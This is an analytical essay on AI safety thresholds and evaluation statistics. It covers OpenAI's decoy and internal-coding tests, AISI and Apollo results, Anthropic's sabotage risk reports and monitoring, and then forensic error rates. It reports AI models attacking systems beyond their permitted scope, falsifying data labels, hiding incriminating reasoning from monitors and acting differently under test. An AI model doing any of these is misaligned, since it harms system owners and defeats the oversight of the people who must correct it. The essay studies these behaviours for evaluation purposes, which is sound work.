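Astra's best-known score of zero comes from a test with decoys. OpenAI designed the test after agents running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a decoy, a second copy of the secret the model was looking for, in surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a rerun later that month,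 Sol went after them in 59.6% of tests and Astra again in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

A few trials are enough to show that Astra attacks decoys less often than Sol on this test. If their rates were the same, the chance of Astra having even ten clean runs in a row would be about one in 3,000. Showing that Astra's own rate is very low takes far more trials. With no attacks, the upper bound on its rate would be 1% after 300 runs and 0.1% after 3,000. The text of OpenAI's system card gives percentages without the number of runs.

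For its simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn. An AI monitor then graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI counted 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neither model received a level 4 flag, but by the rule of three, the rate of such actions could still be as high as 55 per million tasks.

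However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to see. The total fell, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent.

These results compare Astra with an earlier model, so they don't show whether Astra is good enough. A model that attacked decoys 28% of the time would also have halved Sol's rate, but few people would want to release it on that basis. Astra received about 630 level 3 flags per million tasks. If people gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, the total number of flags would rise despite the lower rate. OpenAI calls the prevalence of this behaviour very low but does not name a rate that would have been too high.

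OpenAI requires an Astra model to pass a "blocking alignment evaluation" before employees can use it internally. In its announcement, OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after the Hugging Face incident, but it gives no pass mark there or in the system card. It also promises not to accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", but does not say what the limit is.

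### The same model in other situations

OpenAI published the system card on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. In the revision, which it describes as a clarification, OpenAI added an important warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI considers the decoy test limited evidence about other tasks because it covers only two planted services in unusually difficult hacking challenges.

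OpenAI's card includes results from outside testers that show why the warning was needed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels.

| Situation | Failures | Rate | 95% upper bound |
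|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: instructions don't mention the internet | 60 of 499 | 12% | about 15% |
| AISI: instructions rule out the internet | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Apollo: standard instructions | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Apollo: instructions explain the harm of inaccurate data | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |

In AISI's exercises, a model failed if it attacked targets outside the exercise, which is close to what the decoy test was meant to detect. Astra never did this in OpenAI's test but did it in 12% of AISI's runs. Changing the instructions reduced the rate by a factor of 30, so a developer with a cutoff of 1% would have passed or failed the same model depending on how it worded the task.

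Apollo's result also shows how easily a small test can miss a real tendency. If the true rate were 0.17%, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have a 60% chance of seeing no failures. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is partly why Apollo doesn't regard its low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The rule of three gives a bound on real-world failures only if the trials are a random sample of real use, and they rarely are. Testers often pick unusually tempting situations, because otherwise failures would be too rare to study. This makes the measured rate higher than the rate in ordinary use. But testers can't include situations they haven't thought of, and new uses appear after release. OpenAI's simulation avoids some of these problems by starting from real tasks, but those tasks came from its own employees, and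 OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its four incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that both had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build alignment tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use.

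Even after incidents have occurred, it is hard to say what the failure rate was. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about 21 per million. It later searched some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in total, or less than one per 100 million. When it recreated this kind of exercise in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A cutoff of one in a million would be easily met in the second search but missed in the first search and the simulation. Whoever sets such a cutoff therefore has to specify the situations it applies to as well as the number.

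### An argument in place of a number

Anthropic's policy recommends that developers whose models have enough access and ability to do serious damage make "a strong argument" that those models will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It sets no maximum rate for the most serious misbehaviour. The argument might draw on limits to what the models can do, monitoring, restrictions on their access, and evidence about their tendencies. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it unilaterally. It expects to meet the standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

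Anthropic first tried this in 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests had not found any, and that the model was not capable enough to have undermined those tests. It then examined eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including tampering with safety research and poisoning the training data of future models, and considered how well Anthropic's safeguards would work against each.

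The main case for this approach is that nobody can measure the rate of catastrophic sabotage directly, but a developer can break the risk into parts that are easier to test. Suppose sabotage succeeds only if a model attempts it and the monitoring misses the attempt. If the model attempted no sabotage in 30,000 trials, the developer could bound the rate of attempts at one in 10,000. If its monitors also caught all of 300 staged attempts, it could bound the rate of misses at one in 100. Multiplying the two gives a bound of one in a million for successful sabotage, using about 30,000 trials instead of the 3 million that direct testing would need.

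The multiplication is valid only if monitors catch real attempts as often as staged ones. Anthropic's incidents give some reason to doubt this. Its offline monitors for sabotage and recklessness would have caught the other incidents it studied closely but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the biased reasoning that accompanied the model's actions also misled the monitor. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour reliably.

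An argument can also include evidence from outside the planned tests. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". A fixed cutoff on its existing tests would not have prompted this change, because those tests had missed the problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly argues that periodically assessing a whole company's misalignment risk is much more promising than assessing a single model on release.

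But the change in rating also shows how loose the standard is. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and raised it because of uncertainty. This precaution seems reasonable, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy and can't tell what would raise the rating again. With a published maximum rate, anyone could check whether a model had exceeded it.

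Arguments also take a lot of work to make and check. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the pilot as a six-month project that needed information from hundreds of people. Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in an argument, but they need a lot of access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported another conclusion in the February report, that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's argument for that conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

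Numerical cutoffs seem most useful for misbehaviour that is common enough to count, such as the level 3 actions in OpenAI's simulation. A developer could set a maximum rate for these actions in advance, then check whether the rate in real use stays below it after release. For catastrophic sabotage, a developer will probably have to rely on an argument, but that argument could include cutoffs. For example, the developer could state beforehand how many staged sabotage attempts its monitors would have to miss before it stopped relying on them.

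## Who decides when the evidence falls near the line?

When a threshold is defined in words, someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. OpenAI had to make that judgement in August 2026 about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In less than four weeks, the company went from being unsure whether Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework, to concluding that it had and then releasing the model.

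### From doubt to release

Internal tests in early August showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and continued the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

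On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

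It is hard to say how much of the pause was due to the threshold. In August OpenAI said it was slowing down because of Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face incident, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. At least one measure clearly came from the threshold. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only in training and tests.

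OpenAI's framework calls for more than this. Under it, the company must "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version lists the security practices that OpenAI requires at High but not at Critical, so the company had to work out a standard while holding the model back. Since OpenAI writes the standard, it also decides when a halt can end. OpenAI never reported a complete halt. On 28 August it restarted the large training run, and four days later it announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

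OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The Critical label therefore required OpenAI to satisfy itself that the safeguards were good enough, but it did not prevent a release.

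### What counts as "many" and "hardened"?

OpenAI sets two alternative conditions for Critical. One requires a model to produce working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The other requires a model to devise new strategies for attacking "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

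Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench provides little evidence about either. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws before, and a model gets full marks for a flaw if one of five attempts succeeds completely. More importantly, the test gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws nobody knows about.

OpenAI's internal version uses 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, which removes most of the concern about contamination. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than Sol on it and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. But the test covers only the JavaScript engine, one component of a browser. Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges, 21 of which involve flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. OpenAI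 doesn't rely on this kind of software alone to keep attackers out, so these successes are weak evidence about hardened systems.

The most direct evidence comes from trials on a widely used browser and operating system, neither of which OpenAI names. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra compromised both, the operating system in less than 12 hours and the browser in 29. The experts then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

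A strict reader might object that the experts intervened when they noticed the problem and set a new target, but this seems more like correcting a mistake in the test than helping with the attack. It is harder to count two systems as "many". It is also unclear whether "critical system" includes a browser or only something like the controls of a power station.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, used a wider range of targets. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware (38%), compared with 34 for Sol. The successful attacks included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

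These results conflict less than they seem to. If the seven hardest challenges were a random sample of very difficult targets, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%, since 0.65⁷ is about 5%. Two successes in two trials would be compatible with a rate as low as 22%, since 0.22² is about 5%, so a true success rate of 30% would fit both sets of results. But neither set is a random sample, and OpenAI's wording leaves open whether it tried targets besides the two it describes. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI meant by "hardened". OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened" or how many systems count as "many".

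OpenAI therefore decided what the words meant when it applied them. Its opening summary on 1 September said that Astra could attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is an easier condition to meet than "without human intervention", although the full definition appeared further down. One commentator had already criticised the wording of the 2025 framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high".

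Later evidence bears more on the second condition. After consulting the country's National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's AISI built a simulated company network with strict protections and no planned route in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while Sol failed every time. AISI described some of Astra's research during these attacks as novel. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty, and an early configuration error gave the models access to some resources AISI had meant to withhold. The results still fit OpenAI's conclusion and make the case for Critical stronger than it was in September, but this report appeared on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI had to decide.

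### The people who make the judgement

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold and recommend what to do, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

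People outside OpenAI cannot easily tell how this worked for Astra. The company's announcements between 7 August and 3 September give its conclusions but not the advisory group's recommendation. Under the framework, employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation on capability levels. OpenAI promises the public its reasoning about a release, but not the recommendation, so the public would not learn if the group and the leadership disagreed.

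Accounts also conflict about the staff who do the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the first announcement about Astra. OpenAI denies this. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Specialists may judge evidence in their own field better than a central team would, but they could also apply different standards of proof to the same label.

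Anthropic divides the roles somewhat differently. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold. The officer also decided how to interpret the policy. Before a release, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect members of its board. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

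This gave the board and the Trust a chance to object, but at both companies the first decision lay with executives who were also responsible for the business. They know the model better than anyone else and can act overnight, as OpenAI did, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

Those executives also control the definitions. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but that didn't happen. On 18 August the company promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

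No replacement seems to have appeared since. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November don't include one, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts its tests by the High and Critical thresholds. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the card's conclusion that both new models are Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI has therefore applied its highest label to several models under a document it had expected to revise before using that label.

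### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

OpenAI's statement of 7 August was a decision about what to do while it did not know whether Astra was Critical. A developer could instead wait for proof that a model has reached the threshold. Both rules can use the same tests and the same threshold, but they differ in whether someone must prove that the model is below the threshold or that it has reached it.

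The difference can be very large. Take the earlier example, in which 10% of models are dangerous and their scores average two standard deviations above those of harmless models. Suppose that "ruled out" means a probability of danger below 5%, and "proved" means a probability above 95%. For 1,000 models, each rule gives these results:

| Rule | Score at which the developer acts | Dangerous models caught, of 100 | Harmless models flagged, of 900 |
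|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless danger is ruled out | 0.63 | 92 | 239 |
| Act if danger is more likely than not | 2.10 | 46 | 16 |
| Act only if danger is proved | 3.57 | 6 | 0 |

Requiring proof before acting would miss 94 of the 100 dangerous models, even with a reasonably good test. By the formula given earlier, waiting for a 95% probability of danger makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe when the model might help cause a catastrophe. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act at 5%.

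OpenAI has not published a percentage for "cannot rule out". Without one, the phrase could cover almost anything, since no test can reduce the probability of danger to zero. Under a different trigger in the framework, the company starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. If "likely" means more likely than not, this trigger corresponds to the middle row of the table. In August, OpenAI acted on weaker evidence than that trigger requires.

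The precautionary rule also gives developers better incentives. Suppose a company's tests reveal nothing. The probability of danger then stays at 10%, which is too high to rule out, so the company has to add safeguards until it can produce better evidence. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, the company could carry on as before and would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

Anthropic had already used the precautionary rule in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it activated ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. It explained that it had clearly ruled out this need for every earlier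 model but could not do so for Opus 4. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

The protections included filters that blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 and released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the weaker ASL-2 standard on the same day, so the rule did not push every model up to the next level.

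A false alarm about Opus 4 would have caused some unnecessary security work and blocked some legitimate scientists' questions. A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level could stop a model's development. When false alarms do more harm, a developer needs a higher probability of danger to justify acting, unless misses also become proportionally worse. This may be why OpenAI applied the rule to its safeguards on 7 August but paused only the work that didn't comply with them. OpenAI spent the next 25 days looking for an answer about Astra, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 with the question about it still open.

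### What a precautionary label leaves out

The main objection to labelling models this way is that people can no longer infer from the label what the developer knows. In the table, a developer who acts unless danger is ruled out flags 331 models, of which only 92 (28%) are dangerous. Someone who sees a model labelled "High" might reasonably assume that its developer has good evidence of danger, when the developer may only have been unable to rule it out.

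In the summary of Astra's system card, OpenAI says it determined that Astra "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI found that Astra met the cybersecurity threshold, but it explains in the biology section that it was treating Astra as High as a precaution. Someone who read only the summary would not know that the two ratings rested on different standards of proof.

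The problem gets worse if a company applies the same label to every new model. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. This was sensible, since OpenAI began treating a model as High in that category two months later. But if every new model is presumed to be High, readers can't tell from the label which one first met the standard. OpenAI's 2023 framework also had Low and Medium levels, which it dropped in 2025 because they made no difference to its safety work. One commentator, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that they had still helped people think about how capable different models were. With only two levels, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cybersecurity rating, although the median cost per attempt on AISI's network was $429 for the older model and $168 for the newer one.

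Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work at first, including efforts to find and fix security flaws. If Astra had been well below Critical, the people doing that security work would have lost some help for no benefit.

None of this is a good reason to wait for proof before adding safeguards. Readers lose information when a developer uses one word for both its decision to take precautions and its finding about a model's capability, but the developer can report the two separately. OpenAI did this well in August, when it announced strict precautions and said it had not yet established whether Astra was Critical. In the system card it published later, it went back to a single label for each kind of risk.

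## What do forensic error rates count as an error?

A forensic examiner who can't tell whether two fingerprints came from the same finger can report that the comparison was inconclusive, an option missing from OpenAI's labels. Researchers disagree about how to score inconclusive answers when calculating examiners' error rates. In one large study of bullets, the false-alarm rate is 0.7% or 66%, depending on how researchers score those answers.

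Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, an often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clearer print from a known person. Firearms examiners use a microscope to compare the fine marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Both usually choose between three conclusions: identification (the same source), exclusion (different sources, which firearms examiners call elimination) and inconclusive. American examiners generally have no numerical cutoff for choosing between them. Under the standard that most firearms examiners use, two bullets match if their marks agree so well that it is a "practical impossibility" that different guns fired them, and the examiner judges how much agreement that takes.

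*How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" has two cutoffs instead of one. The examiner calls a pair an identification if its apparent similarity is above the upper cutoff, an exclusion if it is below the lower one, and inconclusive if it is in between.

For most of the twentieth century, hardly anyone measured how accurate these conclusions were. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court listed error rates among the things judges should consider before admitting scientific evidence. But in 2009 the US National Research Council found that courts still admitted much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing", as quoted in *After uniqueness the evolution of forensic science opinions*. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology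 (PCAST) called for "black-box" studies. In these studies, researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose true source the researchers know. They then compare each examiner's conclusion with the truth, without asking how the examiner reached it.

### Two black-box studies

The first large study of this kind for fingerprints, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), came out before PCAST's report. In it, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 of the pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the team, from the FBI and the research contractor Noblis, searched an FBI database of some 580 million fingers for prints that resembled the latent ones.

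Examiners wrongly reported an identification six times in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.15%. They wrongly reported an exclusion 450 times, in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Ulery and colleagues note that examiners work in a culture that regards false identifications as the more serious mistake. This may partly explain the gap, since it would lead examiners to demand more evidence for an identification than for an exclusion.

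These figures describe examiners working alone, but laboratories often have a second examiner check the result. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent check would probably have caught all six. A second check helps less with false exclusions, because many examiners make the same mistake on some pairs. If mistakes were independent, two examiners would both exclude about 0.3% of matching pairs, but Ulery and colleagues estimate 0.85%.

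The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a government research centre, ran a similar study of firearms, which Monson, Smith and Peters published in 2023. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, describe the part that covered bullets. Its 173 examiners mostly made 15 or 30 comparisons each, from a pool of 228. The bullets came from three types of gun and a single brand of ammunition. Leaving aside a few bullets that examiners considered unsuitable, these were their conclusions:

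| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

Slightly more than half of all answers were inconclusive. The share was 65% for bullets from different guns and 20% for bullets from the same gun.

### Scoring the inconclusives

With only two possible answers, the error rate would be easy to calculate. With three, the same table supports several error rates:

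| Treatment of inconclusives | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 20/2,842 = 0.7% | 41/1,405 = 2.9% |
| Left out | 20/981 = 2.0% | 41/1,117 = 3.7% |
| Counted as half an error | 950.5/2,842 = 33% | 185/1,405 = 13% |
| Counted as wrong | 1,881/2,842 = 66% | 329/1,405 = 23% |

Luby and Kadane note that both studies reported their error rates by the method in the top row, which gives the lowest figures. PCAST suggested leaving inconclusives out, according to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024). For fingerprints, this would raise the rate of false exclusions from 7.5% to 14%, while counting inconclusives as wrong would raise it to 55%.

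Whether inconclusives are "counted as correct" is disputed. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend a study of handwriting examiners by a team from the FBI, Noblis and another company. They object that inconclusives aren't counted as correct, since they don't raise the rate of correct answers. That is true, but the error rate is the same as if they were, because inconclusives are still included in the denominator. An error rate alone doesn't show how often examiners were right. In the firearms study, examiners correctly eliminated only 34% of the pairs from different guns, which makes an error rate of 0.7% much less impressive.

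An examiner can lower the error rate a long way just by answering less often. Take the earlier pair of bell curves, two standard deviations apart, and let them now describe how similar two samples look when they come from different sources and from the same source. With a single cutoff at 1, the examiner is wrong about 16% of the time. An examiner who reports the middle scores as inconclusive gets these results instead:

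| Scores reported as inconclusive | Share of pairs | Error rate, inconclusives left out | Error rate, inconclusives counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| 0 to 2 | 48% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| −1 to 3 | 84% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The error rate falls from the top row to the bottom row because the examiner answers only the easiest sixth of the questions in the bottom row, not because the examiner is any better at telling samples apart.

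Sensitivity, the distance between the two curves, is supposed to measure an examiner's skill separately from the cutoff. But the standard formula needs a yes or no for every pair, so the analyst again has to decide how to count the inconclusives. In the firearms data, sensitivity is 3.8 if inconclusives are left out, 3.2 if they are counted as eliminations, and 1.5 if they are counted as identifications. If every examiner had used the same two cutoffs on curves of equal width, the last two figures should have been about equal. They may differ so much because examiners have very different standards for eliminating a gun.

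In 2020, Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas compared several ways of scoring firearms studies, including one that counts an inconclusive as an elimination. Scoring this study that way gives an error rate of 0.7% for bullets from different guns and 23% for bullets from the same gun. This method makes sense if the person who receives the report will do the same thing after an inconclusive as after an elimination. Hofmann and colleagues also suggested different rates for different purposes. A forensic method can be judged by how often examiners err on bullets from different guns, but a court presented with an identification wants to know how often identifications are wrong. In this study, 20 of 1,096 identifications were wrong, or 1.8%.

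Swofford and colleagues object that the second kind of rate depends on how many pairs of each type the researchers chose to include. The firearms study used about twice as many comparisons of different guns as of the same gun. If the numbers had been equal, 0.9% of identifications would have been wrong. If only one pair in 100 had come from the same gun, about 48% would have been wrong, with the same examiners and cutoffs. This is the base-rate effect again, and a court can't assume its cases have the same base rate as the study.

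### Can an inconclusive answer be a mistake?

Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an "inconclusive" answer can be an error. They pointed out that otherwise an examiner could achieve an error rate of zero by answering "inconclusive" every time. In their view, giving that answer when the marks are clear enough for a definite conclusion is an error, and possibly a serious one, because it can neutralize evidence that would have helped to convict or clear someone. They proposed that a panel of independent experts, or a majority of the study's participants, decide which of the three conclusions each pair justifies. Any other answer would count as an error.

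The fingerprint study gives some idea of how common such errors might be. In 4.8% of decisions on matching prints, the examiner didn't report an identification even though most of the other examiners given that pair correctly identified it. Some of these decisions were false exclusions, which already counted as errors. Majority scoring would count the rest as errors too.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, reply that an error is a false statement. Two bullets either came from the same gun or did not, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has asserted neither. Dror and Scurich's proposal would judge answers against what other examiners think the evidence supports, rather than against what happened.

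Majority scoring could turn true answers into errors. In a 2021 study by Law and Morris, 15 of 17 examiners called one pair of cartridge cases inconclusive because the gun had left few reliable marks. Both came from the same gun, so an examiner who reported an identification would have been right, but majority scoring would have counted the answer as wrong. Dror and Scurich accept this because they think an examiner needs a justified basis even for a true conclusion. That is a reasonable requirement, since a lucky guess in one case doesn't help in the next. But a study that scored true answers as errors would no longer measure how often examiners are wrong about whether cartridge cases came from the same gun.

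Biedermann and Kotsoglou also deny that each pair has a single right conclusion. Even if two examiners agree about how strong the evidence is, they may differ about the base rate or about how bad each kind of mistake would be. By the formula given earlier, they should then use different cutoffs, so one may report an identification and the other an inconclusive even if neither has misread the marks. Their argument seems correct, and it is a serious problem for any answer key that experts draw up by vote.

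Their answer to the objection that an examiner could get a perfect score by never reaching a conclusion is less convincing. They say that such an examiner would soon run out of work. But they acknowledge that someone could answer "inconclusive" a little too often during a test and reach conclusions more readily in real cases, and the published error rate would then be too low.

### Reporting all six numbers

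Swofford and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, avoid much of this argument by separating two questions: how well a method distinguishes same-source samples from different-source samples, and whether the examiner followed the method. An inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect on the first question, but it can be appropriate or inappropriate on the second. If a certain amount of agreement justifies an identification under a laboratory's rules, an examiner who finds that much and still reports an inconclusive has broken the rules, whether or not the samples came from the same source.

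For the first question, Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing a full table of how often a method gives each of its three answers (identification, exclusion or inconclusive) for same-source pairs and for different-source pairs. In their example, two methods each make false identifications for 1% of different-source pairs and false exclusions for 1% of same-source pairs. The first method is inconclusive for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the second for 40% of same-source pairs and 10% of different-source pairs. Their error rates are identical, but an inconclusive from the first method is four times as probable if the sources differ, while an inconclusive from the second is four times as probable if they are the same.

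The two black-box studies found something similar. In the firearms study, an inconclusive was about 3.2 times as likely for bullets from different guns as for bullets from the same gun, so it was modest evidence that the guns were different. In the fingerprint study, examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion when the prints matched, counting the latent prints they considered unusable, so the lack of a conclusion was evidence of a match. A juror who heard "inconclusive" would probably take it as no evidence either way, and nobody could tell from the error rates that this was wrong in both studies.

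The second question, whether the examiner followed the rules, is harder to answer in practice because a laboratory can check this only if the rules are specific, and "sufficient agreement" is too vague. Swofford and colleagues conclude that laboratories without detailed written procedures probably cannot show that a result came from a reliable method.

Luby and Kadane look at the pattern of inconclusives instead of classifying each one. Suppose that eight examiners judge the same four pairs and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the others never did, the examiners explain the result. If all eight gave that answer for one pair and for no other, the pair explains it. Luby and Kadane calculate each examiner's share of inconclusives and each pair's share, and measure how much the shares vary:

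r = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between pairs).

They then treat a fraction r of the inconclusives as potential errors. For fingerprints, r is 6.5% when the prints match and 15.5% when they don't, so most of the inconclusives came from difficult prints. For bullets from different guns, r is 74% among examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun from its fine marks. Adding 74% of these examiners' inconclusives to their false identifications gives a failure rate of about 43%. Their error rate would be 0.8% if inconclusives counted as correct and 58% if they all counted as wrong.

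Other examiners in the study never made such eliminations. Luby and Kadane suggest this may be because of laboratory policy. The FBI forbids its examiners to make them without access to a gun of the same make and model, and although FBI staff didn't take part, other laboratories may have the same policy. For this group, the error rate on different guns is 0.4% if inconclusives count as correct and 100% if they are left out, because the only remaining conclusions are false identifications. The estimate of r is also unstable for this group, and rises from 25% to 99.5% when Luby and Kadane allow for examiners having seen different bullets. Nearly every answer was inconclusive, which left very little variation to divide between examiners and bullets.

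In a published reply, *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann welcomes the attention to individual examiners but worries that the method brings back the idea of an erroneous inconclusive. If no single inconclusive can be an error, it is hard to see how 74% of them can be. Luby and Kadane call their figure a failure rate instead of an error rate, but Biedermann doubts that courts will know how to use the distinction. Biedermann also insists that "inconclusive" describes what an examiner says about a pair of bullets, not the pair itself, even when the pair is difficult.

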